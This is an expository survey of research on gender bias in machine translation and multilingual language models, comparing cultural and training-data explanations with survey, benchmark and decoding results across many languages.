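The study used 657,335 results of the Implicit Association Test from 39 countries to measure how strongly people associate men with careers and women with family. In this test, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, one key is for words for men and career words such as "salary", and the other is for words for women and family words such as "wedding". In another round, the pairing is reversed. People who are slower in the reversed round are taken to associate men with careers.

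Lewis and Lupyan measured the stereotype in texts using word embeddings, the kind of number lists that Klein and colleagues examined in their Dutch model. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. If "he" and "brother" are closer to "office" and "salary" than "she" and "sister" are, the texts contain the stereotype. Lewis and Lupyan calculated this separately for Wikipedia and for film and television subtitles.

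In countries where texts in the main language contained stronger associations, people also tended to show stronger associations on the test. The correlation was 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles. Lewis and Lupyan also compared British and American English on 31 versions of the test, most of which had nothing to do with gender. Where British texts linked two ideas more strongly than American texts did, British participants tended to do so as well. British and American English have practically the same grammar, so grammar can't explain this link between texts and people.

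Grammar is still relevant because some languages have separate job titles for men and women. English has "waiter" and "waitress" but only one word for "teacher", while some languages have such pairs for most occupations. Languages with separate titles for a larger share of occupations tended to show a stronger association in the test (a correlation of 0.57). Grammatical gender itself made no reliable difference. French has grammatical gender, for example, but many of its job titles are the same for men and women, such as *juge* ("judge").

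In languages with more separate titles for men and women, texts tied occupations more closely to one gender, with a correlation of 0.77 in Wikipedia. "Secretary" has a stronger gender association in Italian, which has *segretario* and *segretaria*, than in English. This could be because Italian writers use *segretaria* when the secretary is a woman, so the word appears in contexts about women, while the English word appears in contexts about both women and men.

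Grammar and culture are not independent causes. Separate titles for men and women may let more of a society's stereotype into its texts, and people who grow up reading those texts may learn the stereotype from them. It could also work the other way, with societies that care more about the distinction keeping more pairs of titles. Lewis and Lupyan think the first direction gets some support from how slowly the structure of a language changes. But job titles are among the easier parts of a language to change. The Dutch committee that made titles neutral and the Ukrainian rules for feminine ones both followed changes in opinion. Whichever direction is right, you can't divide the bias in an Italian translation into one part caused by grammar and another caused by culture.

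Lupyan told Carnegie Mellon University that the results are correlational, but that their persistence under various controls "does suggest a causal influence". There are reasons to be more cautious. The median age of a country's population predicted its test score better than the texts did, with a correlation of 0.61, and Lewis and Lupyan can only speculate about why. The test was in English even for people in non-English-speaking countries, and its critics doubt that it is reliable or reveals much about behaviour outside the laboratory. Neither texts nor job titles reliably predicted what participants said when asked directly about men, women and careers.

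Another analysis did find a difference for grammatical gender, though in texts rather than people. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, it found more prejudice against women in texts in gendered languages than in 17 genderless ones, even after controlling for measures of gender equality and development. In the gendered languages only, words such as "competent" and "confident" were closer to male words than to female ones. Grammatical agreement can distort such comparisons, because it alone puts masculine adjectives near words for men. Lewis and Lupyan dealt with this by comparing masculine words only with masculine words and feminine words only with feminine words.

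### A survey in four countries

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, September 2026) is a large study that compares local beliefs with the output of language models and includes countries well outside Europe. The researchers first surveyed 695 adults recruited through Facebook advertisements (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States). They asked who most often performs each of 22 roles in the respondent's country. Twelve roles were occupations and ten were household activities, such as shopping for groceries or making decisions about large purchases.

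Answers ranged from −2 ("almost always done by men") to +2 ("almost always done by women"). An average near 0 means people think men and women fill the role about equally.

In all four countries, people associated caring for the elderly with women, and engineering and handicrafts with men. The largest disagreements were about service jobs, and India was usually the exception. Respondents in the United States strongly associated secretaries with women, while those in India associated them with men. The association of hairdressers with women was strong in the United States, moderate in Kenya and Nigeria, and close to neutral in India. Waiters and bartenders were close to neutral everywhere except India, where people associated them with men.

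These beliefs were often accurate. Across the 12 occupations, the answers from only 30 American respondents had a correlation of 0.95 with official labour statistics, compared with 0.42 for the Indian answers. The Indian correlation was 0.89 for five formal occupations, including doctor and secretary, but about zero for informal work such as subsistence farming. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the statistics for informal work are inaccurate, because labour surveys tend to undercount women in it. The respondents were also younger, more urban and more educated than their countries as a whole.

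Translation tests based on one country's gender stereotypes can give misleading results for another country's language. The GENDEROUS dataset, for instance, sorted its occupations by American labour statistics. If a system translated the English "secretary" as a man in Hindi, the translation would count as a masculine default or even an anti-stereotypical choice in a test based on American figures, but as stereotypical according to the beliefs of the Indian respondents.

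### Direct questions and stories

Kazemi and colleagues then tested eight language models. Five were general-purpose, including GPT-5.1, and three were adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. The experiment tested how the models answer questions and write new text, not how they translate, so its results are only indirect evidence about translation.

When the five general-purpose models were asked the survey questions directly, their answers were close to the local ones, with an average correlation of 0.81 across the four countries. This is good evidence that the models have learned something about local beliefs and don't simply apply American ones everywhere.

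The second task was to write a script or other piece of media about, for example, "an Indian person" working as a doctor, with no mention of gender. Another model then classified the main character as a man or a woman. The average correlation with the local survey fell by about 0.23, and the characters were more often men than the models' direct answers implied, with an average shift of 0.72 points towards men on the scale from −2 to +2.

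The share of men changed most for cooks. Men made up 16 per cent of cooks in the general-purpose models' direct answers and 79 per cent in their stories. Cooks were confused with police officers in the Yoruba prompts, so this number needs some caution. Averaged over all 22 roles, the share of men was 44 per cent in direct answers and 66 per cent in stories.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the language. The table shows the scores as percentages of men, counting a character of unclear gender as half.

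| Language and nationality in the prompt | Direct answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Indian | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba, Nigerian | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Swahili, Kenyan | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa, Nigerian | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| English, American | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| English, Indian | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| English, Kenyan | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| English, Nigerian | 43.0% | 51.3% |

The language of the prompt had a much greater effect on the share of men in the stories than the nationality named in it. Every model's stories had a larger share of men in Hindi and Yoruba than in English. In English, the share was the same whichever nationality the prompt named. If the models had been drawing on information about each country, the Indian and American stories should have differed.

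Grammar doesn't explain the pattern well. Hindi has grammatical gender, and its prompt used the masculine noun *vyakti* ("person") for the character, which may have encouraged masculine characters. But Yoruba has no grammatical gender, and its shift was almost as large. Hausa has masculine and feminine genders, but its shift was too small to be statistically reliable.

Some of the difference between languages may come from how the experiment was set up. In the Hindi condition, the direct questions were in English except for the name of the role, while the story prompts were entirely in Hindi, so moving from questions to stories changed the language as well as the task. The published Hausa example asks about several Nigerians working as doctors rather than one, which could have weakened the effect there. Part of the overall shift also comes from the scoring, since direct answers could score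 −1 or +1 and characters could not. When the researchers put both on the same three-point scale, the shift shrank to 0.54 and was only marginally significant.

Yoruba and Swahili pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", so a reader has to work out a character's gender from names and other clues. Two people checked a sample of 160 stories and mostly agreed with the automatic labels when the gender was clear. But they read the stories in English translation, and the translator may have introduced the "he".

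### Films, doctors and failed instructions

Kazemi and colleagues think the models reproduce the bias of films and television, where about three in four characters are men. They cite earlier studies of Indian and Nigerian cinema. In about 4,000 Bollywood scripts from 1950 to 2020, occupations appeared with men three to five times as often as with women in almost every decade. In 232 Nigerian films, only 18 per cent of the female characters had paid work. If much of the Hindi and Yoruba training text comes from film scripts and subtitles, a model that writes stories in those languages could easily learn this pattern.

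One of the adapted models gives some support to this idea. UlizaLlama3, made for Kenya, had additional training on conversations in which most of the users were pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only model whose characters shifted towards women, although the shift of 0.26 points was just short of statistical significance. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same type of base model, shifted 0.75 points towards men. But the two were tested in different languages, so the training conversations are not the only difference between them.

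Doctors fit this explanation less well. Across all models, their average score was −0.81 in direct answers and −0.33 in stories, a fall from about 70 to 58 per cent men. They were one of seven roles that moved towards women. Kazemi and colleagues say that such roles were already so male that they had little room to shift further towards men, but −0.81 is far from −2. In one international set of feature films, women played only 15.7 per cent of the doctors and healthcare managers, so a model that copied films should have made its doctors more male, as happened with cooks.

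The researchers also tried to correct the stories by adding one of two instructions to the prompt. The first asked for balanced representation of genders, and the second told the model not to default to a male protagonist. With either instruction, every model except UlizaLlama3 produced more female characters than the local survey would justify. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 without an instruction to −0.22 with the first and −0.09 with the second, so it now tended slightly to give women the roles that local people associated with men.

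The third instruction was to match the real demographics of the role in the country named. This avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement. The largest gain for any model under any instruction was 0.02, which is well within chance. The experiment had no control with an added instruction unrelated to gender, so any extra instruction might have disturbed the results somewhat.

It is also unclear what the instructions should have aimed for. Matching the Indian survey would make the model's secretaries men, including for Indian readers who would like that to change, while an even split would reflect the developers' values instead. Kazemi and colleagues leave this choice to the people who use the models and the communities affected.

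### From local beliefs to a translation

According to the explanation from culture, people who see mostly women, or mostly men, doing a job in their country come to associate the job with that gender. When they write about the job, they use the noun form for that gender if they have no particular person in mind, and mention more people of that gender if they do. A translation system trained on these texts then uses the more common form when the English doesn't specify a gender.

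The first link is fairly strong, at least for formal jobs, where beliefs followed the statistics closely in both the United States and India. The second is weaker. Lewis and Lupyan's correlations of around 0.5 leave most of the variation between countries unexplained, and films have far fewer women doctors than hospitals do. The generic masculine can also break the link, because a Latvian journalist who knows that most doctors are women may still write the masculine *ārsts* when referring to no particular doctor.

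The story experiment casts doubt on the last link. The models could describe local beliefs when prompted, but those beliefs mostly didn't affect the gender they gave a character. Translating "the doctor" into Greek is more like choosing a character's gender than describing local beliefs, because the system isn't asked who works as a doctor in Greece. But translation keeps much closer to its source than story-writing does, so the size of the shift may not be the same.

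The explanation from culture is also harder to apply to a language spoken in many countries. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and a system that offers a single "Spanish" mixes texts from all of them. It gives the user one translation of "dentist", even if Mexican and Spanish writers associate the job with different genders. The explanation should work best for languages such as Latvian or Greek, whose speakers mostly live in one country.

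Comparing translations into Latvian and Greek could test this explanation. A translation of "The doctor finished the work" has to show the doctor's gender in both languages. It doesn't have to in Japanese or Korean, so those languages are little use here, even though Japan and Korea have the most striking workforce figures. Women are almost three-quarters of physicians in Latvia, while in Greece, according to Eurostat, men are a slight majority. If translations follow local workforces, the feminine *ārste* should appear much more often in Latvian output than *i giatros* does in Greek.

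## The explanation from training data: one system carries its associations into every language

Many translation systems now handle dozens of languages with a single model. If such a model has learned, mostly from English texts, to associate doctors with men, it may write the masculine *ārsts* in Latvian as readily as *o giatros* in Greek, even though most Latvian doctors are women.

According to the explanation from training data, a system's gender bias is mostly the same in every target language. Grammar still determines which words show a person's gender, but the system's learned associations determine which gender it uses. Masculine forms are more common than feminine ones in the texts of many languages, so a system could learn the same default in each of them separately. It could also learn an association in one language, probably English, and apply it in the others.

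### How a slight lean becomes a fixed choice

*The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) counted words such as "man", "woman", "father" and "mother" in texts in 55 languages. In web pages, masculine words made up 0.260 per cent of all words on average and feminine words 0.212 per cent. English had slightly more feminine words than masculine ones. The balance varied with the kind of text, but 16 languages, including Spanish, French and Italian, had more masculine words in all three collections tested.

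The count covers only about thirty nouns for people and relatives. It leaves out occupations, articles and adjectives, so it misses most uses of the generic masculine. It also doesn't show who is speaking, which matters in languages where "I am happy" has a masculine and a feminine form. Many systems learn from the proceedings of the European Parliament. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that in the English–French part, men spoke more sentences than women in every age group except the youngest, which contributed under 1 per cent of the text.

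In the earlier example, German texts use the masculine for 70 out of 100 doctors and the feminine for 30. When a system trained on these texts translates "The doctor finished the work", it gives *der Arzt* a probability of about 0.7 and *die Ärztin* about 0.3. So far, the system has only reproduced the imbalance in the texts.

The exaggeration comes from decoding, the procedure that turns these probabilities into a sentence. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word. Beam search tracks several partial sentences at once and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Both give the same result every time, so the doctor is a man in all 100 of 100 such sentences.

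The alternative is sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. It would produce about 70 men and 30 women. A setting called temperature (*T*) covers the range in between. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(masculine) = 0.7^(1/*T*) / (0.7^(1/*T*) + 0.3^(1/*T*))

| Procedure | Expected masculine translations out of 100 |
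|---|---|
| Sampling, *T* = 1 | 70 |
| Sampling, *T* = 0.5 | 84 |
| Sampling, *T* = 0.25 | 97 |
| Always the most likely form | 100 |

A system that always chooses the most likely form in effect applies a threshold of one half. If a language's texts use the masculine for 51 per cent of doctors, the system translates every doctor as male, just as it would if the figure were 99 per cent. If 70 per cent of the nurses in the same texts are women, it translates every nurse as female. Two languages can therefore have very different texts and get the same translations, or have similar texts and get opposite ones. In practice, the rest of the sentence also changes the probabilities, which may be why an adjective such as "shy" was enough to make some of the GENDEROUS translations feminine.

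Sampling isn't an easy remedy, because random choices also produce more bad translations. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. The paper's fully trained system scored 14 points higher with search than with sampling.

One experiment compared pronouns in German-to-English translations from two systems that both scored 16.2 for translation quality. The first was fully trained and used sampling, and the second was barely trained and used beam search. Where the human translation had "she", the first system wrote "she" 35 per cent of the time and the second only 4 per cent. Beam search replaced some female pronouns with male ones but never the reverse.

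The difference in training could explain part of this gap. But beam search also moved the English output of fully trained systems towards male pronouns, which were more common in the training texts. It moved German output towards *sie*, which is more common than *er* ("he") because it can mean "they" or "you" as well as "she". Beam search therefore favours the more frequent word, whether it is masculine or feminine.

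### Translating through English

Paired texts are scarce for many combinations of languages, so some systems translate through English. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives an example from Google's system. The Bulgarian sentence *Shtastliva săm* ("I am happy") has a feminine adjective, which shows that the speaker is a woman, but the French translation wrongly used the masculine word for "happy". The system most likely produced the English "I am happy" first, which doesn't show the speaker's gender, and then used its default in French.

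In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) tested how much the choice of bridge language matters. They trained systems on transcripts of TED talks and translated 278 sentences between French and Italian in both directions. Each source sentence made the person's gender clear. The table shows how often the systems produced the correct form of a gendered word when speakers talked about themselves.

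| Bridge language | Feminine words correct | Masculine words correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 29.4% | 45.7% |

The scores are low partly because a synonym of the expected word counted as a failure, so not every failure is a gender error. The difference between the columns is still large. A bridge language preserves the speaker's gender only if the words used in the sentence mark it. Spanish helped because many of its adjectives change with the speaker's gender. German has grammatical gender too, but an adjective after "I am" doesn't change, so *Ich bin glücklich* ("I am happy") is the same from a man or a woman.

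The loss was smaller when speakers talked about someone else, as in "my dad felt alienated", because "dad" shows the gender in English too. In these cases, the systems got 39.8 per cent of feminine words and 58.3 per cent of masculine words right when translating through English.

When a system translates through English, its translations from Bulgarian, Italian or French all depend on how it handles an English sentence. This alone could make its errors look alike across many language pairs.

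Cabrera and Niehues also had the same systems translate directly, without first translating into English. They had trained these systems only on pairs that included English, and feminine accuracy for speakers hardly improved, reaching 20.2 per cent. Direct translation depends on the system's internal representation of a sentence, the numbers it computes from the source before it writes the translation. The researchers tried several changes that made these numbers depend less on the source language, and each change helped the systems preserve gender. A representation shared between languages can therefore carry either the correct gender or a stereotype into a translation.

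### Associations shared between languages

A multilingual model uses largely the same internal settings for all its languages, so what it learns from English can affect its Greek. An association between "doctor" and "he" might carry over to the Greek word *giatros* even if the Greek training texts were perfectly balanced.

In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) looked for shared associations in ten languages, including Spanish, Greek, Latvian and Hindi. They had a small language model, Mistral-7B, describe nouns with adjectives, then translated the adjectives into English so that their endings couldn't reveal the noun's gender. They trained a second program to guess the gender from the translated adjectives in nine of the languages and tested it on the tenth.

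It was right in 57.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 62.3 per cent when it was trained and tested in the same language. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent for Bulgarian but close to chance for Latvian (51.7 per cent) and Hindi (48.8 per cent).

Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the model has similar biases in different languages, but the languages' shared noun genders could be a simpler explanation. Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese inherited many nouns from Latin together with their genders, so the word for "moon" is feminine in all four. A program could learn that "pale" goes with feminine nouns without the model associating paleness with women. The gender of such nouns is also weak evidence of what the model associates with doctors.

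Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested stereotypes about people. They took English sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes, such as "I am emotional", and translated them into 29 other European languages. Where the grammar shows the speaker's gender, they compared two versions, such as the Slovak *Som emotívny* from a man and *Som emotívna* from a woman. Otherwise, they added a phrase such as "he said" or "she said". They then calculated how likely a language model was to produce each version:

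masculine rate = P(masculine version) / (P(masculine version) + P(feminine version))

A rate of 0.5 means that both versions are equally likely. The researchers left out Maltese, because its translations were poor, and Turkish, because the added phrases didn't work there. They tested 24 models on the remaining 28 languages, including English, and found 13 of the 16 stereotypes in every language. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes. There were some local exceptions, such as in Czech, where three models made for European languages reversed the stereotype that men are childish.

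This is strong evidence that the stereotypes are widespread, but not that they spread from English. European students ranked jobs in nearly the same order in seven languages, so texts in each language may already contain similar stereotypes. Two families of models, Llama and Qwen, showed stronger stereotypes in the languages they officially support than in others. This is consistent with models learning stereotypes from texts in each language, although a model that handles a language poorly would show weak stereotypes in it anyway. The test sentences also came from English, so they may not cover stereotypes specific to one country.

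A system could have the same stereotypes in two languages but a different default gender in each. In English, the model Aya 8B had a masculine rate of 0.43 for sentences about feminine stereotypes and 0.57 for those about masculine ones. In Swedish, the rates were 0.21 and 0.38, although the sentences were almost identical and neither language marks the speaker's gender. The gap was similar in both languages, but the Swedish rates were much lower overall. If a system always picked the more likely version at these average rates, its English output would follow the stereotypes, while its Swedish output would be feminine throughout. This is only an illustration, because Rowe and colleagues measured probabilities, not translations.

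### The same models in different languages

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, compared six language models with people. They told each model that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had it fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about the candidate. They repeated this 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

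Their main results concern emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The table shows Cohen's *d*, which is women's average score minus men's, divided by the typical spread of scores within each sex. The last row shows the same measure for people's ratings of themselves in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
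|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise how much the models' values differ from those of local people. The models' range is about 2.5 times as wide as that of people in 48 countries, and Claude's value in Korean is five times that of Korean people. The researchers conclude that bias can grow when a model built mainly for English works in another language.

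But the ratio is so high partly because the Korean human value is low. The three American models averaged 1.35 in English and between 1.20 and 1.29 in the other languages, so their stereotypes were no stronger outside English. The differences between models were far larger, with Claude averaging 1.69 over the four languages and HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, only 0.12. The overall strength of the stereotype therefore depended mostly on the model. This supports the explanation from training data, although the companies' later tuning could also be responsible.

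The content of the stereotype changed more. The researchers ranked the 16 questions about emotionality by how much the scores for women and men differed, then compared the rankings between languages. The correlation averaged 0.44, but for Claude it was 0.83 between English and Japanese and only 0.26 between English and Korean. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but they don't suggest that a model simply repeats its English associations in Korean.

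In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between languages. They tested 12 models in English and Chinese, and nine of them in French, on 18 occupations. The models either chose a word such as "man" or "woman" for an occupation, or wrote a story or news report about someone in it. The score was the share of women minus the share of men, from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women).

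This balance was above 0.6 in English news reports and below −0.4 in French stories. French news reports leaned towards women, so the effect of language depended on the task. The link between occupations and gender also varied: in English, it was strong when models chose a word and almost absent in news reports, while in Chinese it was moderate to strong in all three tasks. The combination of language and task had the largest statistical effect in the study. A model that carried one fixed set of associations into every language wouldn't produce this pattern.

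Much of what looked like cultural difference came from names and wording, so it doesn't show that the models had learned each country's culture. Feng and colleagues trained a program to recognise which language a cultural detail, such as a place or a dish, came from. It was right 99 per cent of the time with the original wording, but only 56 per cent after they translated the details into English and hid the names. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

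### Defaults and context in translation

Comparing a system's translations into two languages, as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did with Greek and French, is a closer test than inventing characters. Separating a system's default from its ability to use context also helps.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* measures both the default gender and the use of context in translations from English into Italian. To measure the default, the researchers replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they" and counted how often models made the occupation masculine. To measure the use of context, they compared pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" and required a model to get both right.

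They tested three related models. Llama2 is a general language model, TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on data that included paired translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions.

| Model | Masculine when the English has "they" | Both sentences of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 85.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 36.7% |

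Llama2 and TowerBase mostly ignored the pronoun. They were right far more often about men in jobs associated with women than about women in jobs associated with men. TowerInstruct did better with women but slightly worse with men, and still failed on almost two-thirds of the pairs. mBART, a dedicated translation system, did marginally better, getting 38.5 per cent of the pairs right. All these models are small and fairly old, so current ones may use context better.

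The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" rose from 0.11 in Llama2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct, but TowerBase's translations were no better than Llama2's. Attention weights don't prove what caused an output, but these suggest that a model can detect a person's gender and still use the default one.

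More translation data left the default at 85 per cent, while training on instructions lowered it by ten points. Frequency in the texts may therefore create a default, but later training can change it. The experiment covered only one target language, so it can't show whether the change would be the same in others.

### Is the system unsure when it should be?

If a source doesn't state someone's gender, a good system should give both masculine and feminine forms a reasonable probability. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested this by translating WinoMT sentences containing "he", "she" or "they" into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, sampling 128 translations of each sentence.

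One of their sentences was "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair". The first set of systems, OPUS-MT, has a separate model for each target language. In all four languages, every one of the 128 translations made the mechanic masculine. If the feminine had a probability of 0.3, as in the example of the doctor, this would practically never happen. Sampling can't restore a form that the system gives almost no probability, so decoding explains only part of the masculine default. (The sampling method also discards very unlikely words, so it may hide a few feminine translations.)

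When the same sentence had "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations used a feminine noun, compared with 72 of the Ukrainian ones and none of the Russian ones. Russian usage may partly explain such results. The feminine noun for "doctor", *vrachikha*, sounds rude, so Russians use the masculine *vrach* for women too, sometimes with a feminine verb. A system that does the same is following normal usage, and a count of feminine nouns would miss the feminine verb.

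The researchers therefore measured uncertainty over the whole sentence. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each option. With two options, H is 0 if the system always picks the same one, 0.88 for a split of 70 to 30, and 1 for an even split. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a version that also takes into account how similar the sampled sentences are, so that a feminine verb after a masculine noun counts as a difference. The table shows the results for M2M100, a single model that translates between 100 languages.

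| Target language | Gender stated | Gender not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| French | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Russian | 1.83 | 2.29 |

Uncertainty should be higher when the English does not state the gender. For M2M100, this was true in Ukrainian and Russian, but in Spanish and French uncertainty was lower. One likely reason is that "she" splits the system's probability between the feminine form and its masculine default, while "they" does not shift probability away from the default.

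The Ukrainian and Russian results don't necessarily mean less bias. When the English did state the gender, M2M100 got it right only about 48 per cent of the time in these two languages, compared with 71 per cent in Spanish and 62 per cent in French. The measure is also affected by variation unrelated to gender, such as whether "they" becomes singular or plural. Still, the same model translated the same English sentences into all four languages, and it handled missing gender information differently in Ukrainian and Russian than in Spanish and French.

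## Does more gender marking bring more bias?

If grammar were the main cause of gender bias, systems should make more gender errors in target languages that mark gender on more words. The errors should also disappear when translating between two languages that mark gender on the same words. Sentences that state a person's gender can test both predictions, because a translation that changes the gender is clearly wrong.

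More gender marking could make an error more visible without making it more likely, because the gendered words in a translation usually agree with each other. If a system had a separate 10 per cent chance of getting each gendered word wrong, a translation with three such words would have a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, of containing an error. In practice, the noun almost always takes the same gender as the article before it, so the chance is closer to the 10 per cent for a single word.

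### WinoMT and its three scores

WinoMT was the first large test of stated gender to cover many target languages. Stanovsky and colleagues assembled it in 2019 from two existing collections of English sentences. Of its 3,888 sentences, 1,826 are about a man, 1,822 about a woman and 240 about someone of unstated gender. Human readers agree about 95 per cent of the time on whom a pronoun such as "her" refers to.

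After a system translates the sentences, one program finds the word that corresponds to the English occupation, and another identifies its gender. Nobody has to translate the sentences by hand, so the test is easy to extend to other languages. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish.

Stanovsky and colleagues calculated three scores. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translation keeps the person's gender. The gender gap is the result for men minus the result for women. The stereotype gap is the result for pro-stereotypical sentences minus the result for anti-stereotypical ones, with US labour statistics defining the stereotypes for every language. Both gaps use a measure called F1:

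F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, recall is the share of women in the English text who are translated with feminine forms, and precision is the share of feminine translations that refer to women. The table shows the results for Google Translate in 2019.

| Target language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
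| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 |

Grammar alone does not seem to explain the order of the languages in the table. Russian and Ukrainian, at the bottom, do seem to fit that explanation, because they mark gender on past-tense verbs as well as nouns and adjectives. But French and Italian mark gender in much the same places, and their accuracy differs by 24 points. The order also depends on the system. Microsoft Translator reached 74.1 per cent in German but only 44.7 per cent in French, the language in which Google Translate did best.

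It isn't clear which language has the most bias, because the two measures rank languages differently. Ukrainian has one of the largest gender gaps and the smallest stereotype gap, while Hebrew shows nearly the reverse pattern. A system that translates nearly everyone as masculine treats nurses and mechanics alike, so its stereotype gap is small. Microsoft's German translations had no gender gap but a stereotype gap of 30.2.

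Stanovsky and colleagues then added "handsome" before each man and "pretty" before each woman. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish, from 37.7 to 48.9 per cent in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 per cent in Ukrainian. Adjectives agree with nouns in gender in these languages, so the translations became more accurate even though they contained more gender marking. The extra hint about the person's gender evidently mattered more than the extra agreement.

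### From French to Italian

WinoMT's source sentences are all in English, so it can't test translation between two languages with similar gender systems. In April 2022, researchers at the University of Geneva tested translation between English, French and Italian in all six directions. They wrote 40 sentences in each language about ten occupations, such as "This mechanic is very serious when it comes to her work". Five services (DeepL, Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator, Reverso and Systran) translated them, which gave 200 translations in each direction. Two people who knew all three languages checked the results. The table shows how often the gender was wrong.

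| Source language | Into English | Into French | Into Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 11.5% | 31% |
| French | 2% | – | 18% |
| Italian | 9% | 10% | – |

Translations into English had the fewest errors, as the explanation from grammar predicts for a language that marks little gender. The French-to-Italian result is much harder to explain this way. In French, the sentence about the mechanic begins *Cette mécanicienne est très sérieuse*, with a feminine demonstrative, noun and adjective. The Italian, *Questa meccanica è molto seria*, needs the same three words to be feminine. The services could have kept the gender of each word, but they still got 18 per cent of the translations wrong. That is a higher error rate than from English to French, where "her" is the only clue. They got only 10 per cent wrong when translating from Italian to French.

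Some services may have translated from French to Italian through English, which would remove two of the three clues, but this is unlikely to fully explain the result. The French-to-English translations lost the gender in only 2 per cent of cases, so if every service had gone through English, the final error rate should have been close to the 31 per cent for English to Italian. The clues in the French therefore seem to have helped, but not enough to prevent all the errors.

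The researchers suspected that the systems had less or poorer Italian training text, but they did not test this. Italian vocabulary may also play a part. *Meccanica* can mean a woman mechanic, but it much more commonly means mechanics as a subject. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, the models Llama2 and TowerBase never translated "mechanic" as *la meccanica*, even when the English had "she". Target languages can differ in how rare or ambiguous their feminine nouns are, as well as in how many words they mark for gender.

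Stereotypes had a larger effect than the choice of languages. Of the 163 errors in the Geneva experiment, 149 were in sentences where the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job. The services gave the wrong gender to 34.3 per cent of women in jobs associated with men and 15.3 per cent of men in jobs associated with women. When the gender fitted the stereotype, they were wrong for only 4 per cent of women and 0.7 per cent of men. Nearly three-quarters of the errors about men in jobs associated with women came from one word, "nurse".

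Word order also affected the errors. In translations into French and Italian, they rose from 58 to 83 when the sentence began "When it comes to her work" and mentioned the mechanic afterwards, although the same words had to agree in both versions. But the test used only ten occupations and two sentence patterns, so a few different nouns could have changed the percentages considerably.

### Twenty target languages

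Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, tested many more languages. They wrote rules that generate English sentences in which the person's gender is clear, such as "My nurse is a good father". The largest set has 1.8 million sentences. They translated from English into 20 languages that mark gender and checked the gender of the translated occupation noun.

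They reported unclear results separately from errors. The table shows some results for the larger of two versions of M2M100, the multilingual model that Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested. The last column leaves out the unclear translations.

| Target language | Correct | Wrong | Unclear | Wrong among clear results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74% | 24% | 2% | 24% |
| German | 73% | 26% | 1% | 26% |
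| Croatian | 65% | 29% | 5% | 31% |
| Spanish | 63% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Russian | 60% | 38% | 2% | 39% |
| Italian | 53% | 25% | 22% | 32% |
| Serbian | 52% | 43% | 5% | 45% |
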